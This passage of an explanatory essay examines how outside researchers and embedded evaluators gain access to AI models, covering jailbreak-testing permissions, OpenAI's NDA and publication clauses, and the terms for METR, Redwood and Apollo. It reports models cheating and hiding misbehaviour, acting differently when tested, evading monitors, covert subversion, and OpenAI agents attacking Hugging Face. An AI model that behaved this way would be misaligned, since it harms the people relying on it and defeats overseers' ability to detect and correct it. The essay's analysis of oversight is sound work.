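Compared with the referee check, the affiliation rule stops two more misusers and rejects 160 more genuine researchers, or 80 for each additional misuser stopped, far more than the average of 25. But if each referee check took half an hour, the developer would spend 104 hours on them, more than two and a half weeks of one employee's time.

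All these numbers are made up, and the real ones could favor either policy. If most misusers were enrolled at universities, an affiliation rule would stop few of them. Misusers may also adapt by enrolling in a course or borrowing a student's account. OpenAI's identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse either, as the company warns in *Request Daybreak Access*.

### Substitutes for an affiliation

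In cybersecurity, a record of responsible disclosure is probably the best substitute for institutional affiliation because, unlike a job title, it shows how a researcher behaved after finding a dangerous flaw. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individual researchers with a history of reporting vulnerabilities.

It would work less well for the graduate. Software security has established ways to report a flaw and get credit for it. In his talk, Longpre said that AI safety had nothing comparable, and that someone whose attack worked on several companies' models might have to track down individual employees' email addresses. Bounty confidentiality might also prevent the graduate from describing her best finding to another developer. Newcomers may need access to build the record that would get them access.

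A referee could help with both problems. The graduate's former supervisor could confirm that she stored harmful outputs securely and reported her results before publishing them. Specific details like these would be more useful than a general letter of praise. But if developers gave much more weight to referees they already knew, the system would again reward personal connections.

A sponsoring institution could take responsibility for researchers it doesn't employ. Longpre and colleagues proposed that trusted universities and nonprofits authorize their own networks of researchers, and that the developer trace any misuse to the sponsor's API keys. This accountability also gives the sponsor a reason to refuse unusual people and projects. A university may not want to risk its own access for a former student's jailbreak study, for example.

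Something similar already exists on a small scale. According to a University of Rhode Island notice, an eligible scientist can include colleagues, collaborators and students in Anthropic's free plan for scientists. If the graduate's old lab kept her on as a collaborator, she might be able to use some of its API credit. She would still need permission for the jailbreaks, and her prompts could put the lab's account at risk.

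Developers can also screen the project rather than the person's employer. Anthropic selects the highest-scoring applications to AI for Science, so a good proposal from an independent researcher can, in principle, compete. Anthropic also launched a fellowship that offered six months of funding and mentorship to people "regardless of their level of previous experience", but it planned for only 10 to 15 fellows.

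Graduated access would let an unknown researcher start with a small amount of credit and receive more if she used it well. A developer could give the graduate $100 in credit, review how she used it and then decide whether to give her the other $900. The first $100 would be plenty for a single-turn pilot. In the invented example, the eight unaffiliated misusers could take at most $800 in the first round instead of $8,000. The review would need to allow for authorized jailbreak attempts, or the graduate's research would count against her.

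OpenAI endorsed this principle for cyber work in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which argued that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". But an individual who used Daybreak Blue responsibly for two years would still normally need to join an organization to get Daybreak Red.

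## Reading the non-disclosure and publication terms

Suppose OpenAI hires the student to attack a new model before its release. Her contract would probably authorize the jailbreaks, and she might get a less restricted version of the model to try them on. But she would have to sign an NDA, and OpenAI would have to approve her paper before she could publish it. A few clauses determine whether the work can go into her thesis, and OpenAI published examples of them in November 2025.

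### OpenAI's contract clauses

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one agreement. A publication clause and a confidentiality clause both use the term "Supplier" for the tester. A list of exceptions uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so it may belong to an agreement about research rather than paid services. A student who signs a supplier contract can't assume the researcher's exceptions apply to her.

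The publication clause lets a supplier use her work product for research, education and academic publication. The excerpts don't define work product, but it presumably includes her prompts, results and reports. She either keeps this right or gets it back from OpenAI as a license, which suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns what she produces. Her use must be noncommercial, so a journal article should qualify, but a consultant who sold the same findings to a client would probably break the condition.

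The supplier needs OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". Read literally, that includes a conference talk, a preprint and a draft she emails to her thesis examiners. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer, and she still lacks approval if OpenAI never replies.

The confidentiality clause covers what the supplier learns about OpenAI's business and technology through the work, her own work product, and the terms of the contract. She may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI, apart from the research uses that the publication clause allows. If one of her jailbreaks also worked on Claude, she couldn't warn Anthropic without OpenAI's permission. She also couldn't tell readers which parts of her paper OpenAI had the right to block. She should show the contract to a lawyer before signing it, because the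 excerpts contain no exception for advisers.

A supplier may disclose information that is already public through no fault of hers, that she rightfully received from someone else, or that she can show she already had. The dated records she would need before joining a bounty would also be useful here.

The publication clause also treats OpenAI's non-public models and their outputs as confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, so results from testing an unreleased model can lose this protection if OpenAI releases the model by then.

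This helps the student less than it seems to. First, the definition includes individual versions and snapshots. OpenAI might release a later snapshot than the one she tested, and it is unlikely to release a helpful-only version. Second, the confidentiality clause covers all her work product, whichever model it came from. If both clauses are in her contract, the release may change nothing. One could argue that OpenAI must have meant the release to free her results, because otherwise the publication date would have no purpose in the definition. But she would still need approval, so asking OpenAI which reading it intends would be simpler.

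The researcher's exceptions are more generous. Information stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, except that the researcher must protect a trade secret for as long as it remains one. The two years run separately for each piece of information. If OpenAI described one filter to her in January 2027 and another in June, she could discuss the first from January 2029 and the second from June 2029.

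A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method could easily qualify. A jailbreak is a less clear case, since any user might discover it. The excerpt has no procedure for settling the question, so a researcher who guesses wrong could face a claim for breach of contract. The exceptions also grant no license, so if OpenAI owned the student's work product, she might no longer have to keep it secret after two years but still lack the right to publish it.

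Researchers may also include in a noncommercial publication anything OpenAI has approved in writing, as well as results from a version of its technology that is generally available to the public. Results from public versions don't require approval, which makes this exception the most useful part of the excerpts for an academic.

### Three jailbreaks

Suppose the student gets a snapshot of the model on January 11, 2027, and OpenAI releases the finished model on March 1. She finds two jailbreaks in January. OpenAI patches one in February, but the other still works after the release. In April she finds a third jailbreak on the public model.

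| Jailbreak | Publication under the supplier clauses | Publication under the researcher's exceptions | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in January, still works | With approval | From March 1, for results from the public model | Whether the prompt itself is a pre-release result |
| Found in January, patched in February | With approval | With approval, or from January 2029 if it isn't a trade secret | When the two years begin |
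| Found in April on the public model | With approval if it is part of her contracted work | Without approval | Whether confidential information helped her find it |

Under the researcher's exceptions, the student could publish new results for the jailbreak that still works by running it again on the public model after March 1. She would need permission for those attempts too, because her contract might cover only the tests before release. If the jailbreak worked 20% of the time in January and 12% in March, she could report the 12%, but the 20% would stay confidential if it came from a snapshot that OpenAI never released.

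The prompt is more of a problem because she wrote it while testing an unreleased model, and the exception excludes information from versions that are not generally available. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the prompt, even though anyone can now use it on the public model. She could reply that the March results come entirely from a public version. The excerpt doesn't settle this, so she should get OpenAI's written agreement before publishing the prompt.

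A tester also needs to know which snapshot OpenAI released. METR received checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and November 7, 2025, and learned on November 11 that the later one was final. A tester who mixed results from both would have had trouble separating the results she could publish from those she couldn't.

The patched jailbreak is harder to publish because the student can't reproduce it on the public model. Without approval, she could report that the prompt fails there, but she would have to wait until the two years had passed to report that it used to work. It isn't clear when the two years would begin. The period runs from the disclosure of the information, but OpenAI never disclosed this jailbreak to her; she discovered it. The period might begin on January 11, when she got access to the snapshot, or on the day she found the jailbreak, though OpenAI might argue that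 it never began.

This is strange because a patched jailbreak is often safer to publish than one that still works. OpenAI may well approve a paper about it, since the paper would show that outside testing led to a fix. But if the same prompt still worked on other companies' models, there would be a good reason to delay publication.

If OpenAI is paying her to test the public model when she finds the jailbreak in April, the jailbreak is probably work product, and she needs approval under the supplier clauses to publish it. If she finds it in her own authorized study, through her own account, it probably isn't work product.

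OpenAI might still suspect that the student had used something confidential, such as a description of the classifiers from her January briefing. The researcher's exceptions protect independent discoveries only if the person making them has had no access to the confidential information. The student therefore couldn't rely on that protection even if she had forgotten the briefing, but a colleague who had never worked with OpenAI could. If she expects to do both kinds of research, it would be sensible to have that colleague run the public study and to keep the confidential material away from him.

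### Why developers review papers

OpenAI says it reviews publications mainly to protect confidential information and to check facts. An NDA also allows the company to share more with testers. METR agrees that developers should be able to give outsiders technical details in confidence, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check a report for sensitive intellectual property.

Security can also justify withholding some details. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency in evaluations but would hold back sensitive material such as insights into jailbreaks. Publishing those insights could help people misuse a model. Publishing test questions could also spoil later evaluations, because models might learn the answers in training. The student could follow this advice by reporting how often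 each type of jailbreak worked and leaving out the exact prompts.

There is also a good case for letting a developer check a draft's facts, because the developer may know about an error that the tester can't see. On November 12, 2025, METR learned that a bug might have affected the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint it was testing, and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR learned this before it sent OpenAI a draft, but a review could catch the same kind of mistake.

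Suppose the student reports 200 successes in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 20%. OpenAI then discovers that a filter was accidentally off during 100 of those attempts, 80 of which succeeded. Without them, the rate is

(200 − 80) / (1,000 − 100) = 13.3%.

She should accept that correction. But OpenAI may also object to her conclusion that the model is "poorly protected", which is a judgment about the evidence, and OpenAI has an interest in a more favorable one. She can keep her conclusion if OpenAI is only allowed to point out errors and remove trade secrets. If OpenAI has to approve the whole paper, she may have to soften the conclusion to get even the corrected figure published.

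### METR's experience

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how OpenAI has used its right of approval. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not be approving its conclusions about safety or risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

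METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report includes a conclusion that readers can't check. METR had to estimate how long OpenAI might have used an equally capable model internally before the release. It first assumed 60 days, and then received confidential information from OpenAI. METR could tell readers that it considered its final estimate justified, but it didn't publish the information.

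That report carried almost the same note on independence, so METR had this arrangement more than once. In November, METR could freely publish whatever depended only on "access" that had become public, but by June it was referring to "information" instead. METR doesn't explain the change, and it may mean nothing. It could matter to someone who tests a public model using a confidential setup guide, because some of her information would still be confidential.

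METR's claim about the review is more credible because METR had little reason to draw attention to the weakness of its own position. OpenAI also approved some unflattering material, including METR's observation that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior. But in both evaluations, METR concluded that the models didn't cross the thresholds for severe risk it was considering, so we don't know whether the informal understanding would hold if a finding threatened a launch. The communications team's involvement is also a little worrying, since its job includes protecting the company's image.

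METR had even less freedom in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes those projects as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDAs, in which METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

### Approval and redaction

A redaction right is much narrower than a right of approval because it lets a developer remove certain kinds of information from a report but not block the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, describes such an arrangement in its principles for model assessment. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavorable. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details on its own initiative and tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

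SecureBio has tested OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated under an NDA with a right of approval. OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with SecureBio, or SecureBio may have signed similar terms and relied on OpenAI not to use them against its findings. SecureBio's principles describe how it works but don't include its contract terms, so we can't tell which.

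A tester can also explain redactions after publication. When readers asked about METR's report on GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: details of the assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this had affected the conclusions. A list like his helps readers judge how much they are missing without revealing the confidential details. If METR had removed a success rate, readers would have had much more reason to worry.

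Developers could also answer findings they dispute without suppressing them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for licensed bodies that would assess AI systems. The company would have a set period to fix a problem or dispute a finding. A panel of experts who took no part in the original evaluation would consider technical disputes, and unresolved disagreements would stay in the record. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the assessors tested, the overall result and its limitations.

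The student has no oversight body to send her full report to, but she could offer to print OpenAI's objection next to her finding. This would let the company correct the record without giving it a veto. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division of control for embedded evaluators, in which the developer has a narrow right to redact and the evaluator has editorial control.

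### Early access and bounties

A researcher who joins a program without negotiating a contract gets the program's default publication terms, which vary a lot between programs. OpenAI's 2024 early-access terms had no confidentiality clause of their own, but they let the company use participants' feedback without restriction. If a researcher had sent OpenAI an early draft for comment, the company could have described her finding publicly before she did.

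OpenAI's biology bounties have much stricter terms. The NDA for the 2025 round covered even work on GPT-5, which was already public, and the NDA for the GPT-5.5 round had the same scope. A participant therefore can't rely on the model being public, as she could under the researcher's exceptions. She also can't quote OpenAI's explanation for rejecting her entry.

When OpenAI made the bounty continuous in July 2026, it told earlier applicants that they didn't need to reapply, but it didn't specify in the announcement whether their old NDAs cover the new program. Those applicants should check before testing another model. A researcher who already has a jailbreak from her own study should also ask whether submitting it would make it confidential.

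### Questions to settle before signing

The student has the most bargaining power before she signs, when she can still walk away and test the public model. Informal assurances may be sincere, but the people who gave them could leave the company, so she should try to get the answers to these questions into the contract:

- What work does the contract cover? It should set the same limits as any written permission to jailbreak, and leave her free to publish studies she does outside them. She could attach a list of the jailbreaks she already knows, so that OpenAI can't later claim them as work product.
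- What may the reviewers change? Ideally, they could remove defined kinds of confidential information and point out factual errors, while she kept control of the conclusions. She could also ask OpenAI to approve some details in advance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the system tested, the number of attempts, the methods and the checks for misleading results, subject to security and confidentiality. It would be hard for the company to object to a contract that followed its own advice.
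- How long may the review take? METR sent OpenAI a draft of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on November 14, 2025, and published the report that month, so the review took 16 days at most. A student with less influence might ask for 30 days, with silence counting as approval. If OpenAI could then request one revision and take another 15 days to read it, she should finish her draft at least 45 days before her thesis is due, plus the time she needs for the changes.
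- May she disclose redactions? She should be able to mark where she removed something, describe it in general terms, and tell readers whether it affects her conclusions.
- May she disclose the terms of the contract? At a minimum, readers need to know that she signed an NDA, who reviewed the paper and what the company could have blocked. She could show OpenAI the note it approved for METR and ask to use something similar.
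- When does confidentiality end? For a jailbreak she discovers herself, the contract should give a date, such as two years after she reports it. It should also allow her to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.
- What happens to unfavorable results, and to tests that find nothing? She should be free to publish both on the same terms as any other result. Suppose she tries 500 prompts on one snapshot and none of them works. OpenAI might want to cite that as evidence of safety, and she would need the right to explain that she tested only English prompts for two weeks. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's for this reason, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

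## Evaluators working inside the companies

Suppose the student finishes her thesis and takes a job at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The nonprofit sends her to a developer's office, where she can use some internal systems and talk to some of the staff. As an embedded evaluator, she can study evidence that she couldn't get through a paid account. But the developer controls much of what she sees, and its agreement with her employer determines how much she can publish.

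### What embedding adds to API testing

An evaluator can measure a jailbreak rate with API access alone. That access is much less useful for learning how a model behaves when the developer's own engineers use it, for instance whether it hides its mistakes from them.

Suppose the model hides a mistake in one of every 10,000 internal tasks. If she gave it 5,000 similar tasks through the API, her chance of seeing this at least once would be

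1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the developer had records of two million internal tasks, they would contain about 200 cases. The API tasks might also mislead her. Research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research has shown that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Training records could help the evaluator explain the behavior. They show what the developer rewarded, so she could check whether the model got credit for tasks where it had covered up a mistake. Incident records can include failures the developer never announced, and internal documents let her compare a published safety claim with its earlier drafts and any objections to it. Staff can tell her which records exist and what she has overlooked.

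An evaluator working inside a company would also need time to find gaps in the data. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the two days they had planned and after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

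Even then, three researchers couldn't read everything. Mother Jones reported that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An embedded evaluator with millions of records may have the same problem, so team size matters as well as access.

### Earlier reviews of internal evidence

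Evaluators had seen some internal evidence before the embedding agreements. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage and asked METR to review it. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

Anthropic shared similar material for METR's review of its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

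In May, without being embedded at Anthropic, METR (2026) published its view that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey that the company had used as evidence.

When a developer presents its case and a reviewer looks for weaknesses in it, the reviewer may never know to ask about an incident the developer omitted. An embedded evaluator has a better chance of finding evidence that the developer overlooked or preferred to leave out.

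According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI arranged a similar exercise that summer.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to test its monitoring of internal agents. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

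OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. If the summary omits a detail, readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators thought it unimportant or OpenAI removed it.

These terms may have been acceptable for a first attempt, since OpenAI learned about weaknesses it could fix, but they would be hard on someone starting a research career. If the student had been one of the two researchers, most of her work would be in a report she couldn't show to a future employer. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

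### Negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

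Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot was an exception, as METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this.

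The companies worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second rule applied to individuals and METR wanted six people at each of three companies, it would need 18 people, who couldn't fill in for colleagues at the other companies.

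Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to some of its own staff (METR, 2026). But this restriction might prevent a METR employee who found a weakness at Anthropic from telling a colleague at OpenAI to look for the same one.

Theft is also a risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator holding several developers' internal records would be a more attractive target, which is a good reason to keep those records on the developers' own devices.

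Agreeing on what evaluators may publish is harder, because information a company considers valuable intellectual property may also be evidence of a model's risks. For example, a training method might explain both why a model is so capable and why it deceives its users. An evaluator could protect the method by publishing only her conclusion, but readers would have to trust her.

METR and Redwood faced a version of this problem after the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions, and a contract that protects an evaluator's conclusions doesn't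 remove that concern.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September that set out minimum conditions for evaluations: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Later that month, leading AI executives signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so the companies and evaluators had to settle the terms between themselves.

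### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Privilege protects certain confidential communications with lawyers, so METR might be unable to read an incident analysis written by Anthropic's lawyers, although it might still be able to examine the technical records of the incident. Without customer data, METR also can't check directly whether a problem it finds inside the company has affected people who use Claude.

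Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Suppose METR found that a monitor missed 30% of harmful actions, and Anthropic redacted the figure because it might help an attacker. METR could still publish its conclusion that the monitor was inadequate and tell readers that it considered the figure important and the redaction unjustified.

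Redactions can remove a lot even when the grounds for them are narrow. METR reached its own conclusions in its October assessment of Anthropic, but redactions removed most of its best evidence, so readers had much less to check those conclusions against.

### Three tiers of evaluator

Not every evaluator gets METR's terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
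| Lowest | Narrowly defined investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Evaluators in the middle tier can publicly challenge redactions, as METR can. The biggest difference for publication is therefore between the lowest tier and the other two.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio's principles don't allow a developer to remove results because they are unfavorable, but Anthropic's right of approval could let it block the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterward.

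Anthropic argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. This is a reasonable argument for starting with less access but a weaker one for a right of approval, because redactions and comments on a draft could already deal with secrets and mistakes. An evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier may also hesitate to argue over a critical paragraph.

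Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. In September it named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include model evaluations and adversarial testing. In October the two companies were still working out what access Faculty would have and how it would report its findings. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

### What METR asked for

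The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers generally should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. An employee is more likely to criticize her team's work if her manager isn't in the room. Prompt publication matters because a report on a model's risks is much less useful once the developer has replaced the model.

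METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the evaluators' work into three subjects. Evaluators would assess alignment by studying internal incidents and asking whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behavior. They would assess control by asking whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. They would also measure how much AI was speeding up the developer's own research.

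To answer the question about training, evaluators need more than a list of incidents. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating 100 times in March. The developer trains the model not to cheat, and in April the monitor catches it 20 times. If the monitor catches half of all cases in both months, the true number has fallen from 200 to 40. But the model may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and there could still be 200 cases, of which the monitor now catches 10%.

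The monitor counts 20 cases in both scenarios. An evaluator with the original transcripts could find out which scenario is true by reading some that the monitor didn't flag. The monitor would have missed 20 cases in the hopeful scenario and 180 in the worrying one. If there were 10,000 transcripts in April, a random sample of 500 unflagged ones would contain, on average, about one missed case in the hopeful scenario and about nine in the worrying one. She couldn't run this test with only API access or only the developer's incident reports.

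METR said that independent researchers running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it model access and tokens.

### OpenAI's four assessments

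Each of the four assessors that OpenAI named on November 16 has a specific task:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models and evaluations |
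| Goodfire | Analyze models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and quoted the announcements at length. If all six work full time, they will spend about 104 person-weeks there, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not produce it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. The last claim affects how well the evidence supports the others. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving traces in its reasoning, finding no attempts in internal records would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

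OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training results, and let Apollo send prompts to checkpoints from different stages of training. It may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavorable, UA.News reported. The promise is useful but hard for Apollo to verify, because the same training record could be both commercially valuable and embarrassing.

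Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one covering evaluations, internal use and whether safeguards would detect subversion. The terms for redacting them are a clear improvement on the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

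METR can set its own priorities within the training run and will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, so the records of its attempts could show whether it learned to cheat. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

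Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and so resembles technical consulting more than an audit.

### Approved contacts and attestations

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. NPR reported that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation.

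Even a list that OpenAI compiled in good faith could leave out the most important people. Suppose 200 employees work on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. If OpenAI picked 15 contacts at random, it would miss all five about 67% of the time. The five could contact Apollo themselves, but the approval rule would require them to tell OpenAI first, and people who know about a serious problem may be the least willing to do that.

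Apollo also can't publish what approved employees say unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend. If the monitoring records have a gap on those two days, Apollo has independent evidence and doesn't need an attestation from OpenAI. If Apollo can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

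Caution is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and a rumor may look like an established fact once it appears in an assessor's report. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over claims that only its staff can support. It is also unclear whether a second employee's account would count as independent confirmation. And when Apollo requests an attestation, it reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and the company may then guess who said it.

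### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics compared the November terms with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" and with what METR had received at Anthropic.

| | Summer pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems | Internal code and documents | Similar to risk assessment teams | Material for the agreed claims |
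| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Terms not reported | Approved staff |
| Publication | Broad summary | Findings, without a veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Could not disclose them | Can publicly question them | Can explain their effect |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. The assessors mostly can't find out what went wrong in another team last week by asking a colleague or reading the discussion, as an ordinary employee can.

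Zvi welcomed the assessments as a first step but objected that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap. For example, Apollo could find that a safeguard works well in its tests without learning that managers sometimes let a team skip it to meet a deadline.

Mother Jones also reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the limits it describes largely match those in the announcements.

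The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

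All three were in a dispute with their former employer, which is a reason to read their comments with some care. But they had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, so they knew what those investigators had needed. According to Zvi, OpenAI said it fired the researchers for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, approved employees may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo, which may affect the new assessments.

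OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

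OpenAI has a point that the right amount of access depends on the question being studied. A team that studies one training run needs checkpoints and training records far more than it needs the whole company's messages, and METR will get those checkpoints and records. In its announcement, which ITPro quotes, OpenAI also distinguished investigations that need sustained work on site from those that mainly examine a released model or public documents.

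The lack of a standard is a weaker defense, because METR had published detailed proposals a month earlier, Anthropic had already agreed to broader terms, and Altman had chosen the words "employee-like access" himself. OpenAI could reasonably have said that it needed to start with pilots and would reach that level of access by a certain date, but it gave no such date.

Two planned assessments should show whether evaluators are getting deeper access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run an eight-week study in early 2027 that covers more models and includes information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. METR's wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. Letting OpenAI employees contact assessors without first telling the company would be a much bigger step toward what Altman promised than lengthening the list of approved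 contacts.

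## Judging the independence of developer-selected evaluations

Embedded evaluators see more of a developer's systems than other outsiders do, but the developer chose them and agreed to their terms, so readers have to decide how far to trust the evaluators' reports.

### The argument in steps

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that access programs can't replace independent research, partly because companies may favor researchers who share their values. The argument has four steps:

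1. The developer picks the evaluator, so it can pass over its harshest critics.
2. It sets the scope, so it can steer the evaluator toward questions the model handles well.
3. It can end the access, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be careful.
4. It may control publication, so some criticism never reaches readers.

If all four hold, published evaluations can make a model look safer than it is without anyone falsifying a result.

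Developers can cut off researchers' access, and sometimes do. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during work in the public interest.

The claim that selected evaluators write milder reports is an inference, which the paper doesn't show. Testing it would require giving selected and unselected evaluators the same access to the same model and comparing what they published, and the paper has no such comparison. The fourth step also relies less on the paper than on the approval clauses in contracts like OpenAI's.

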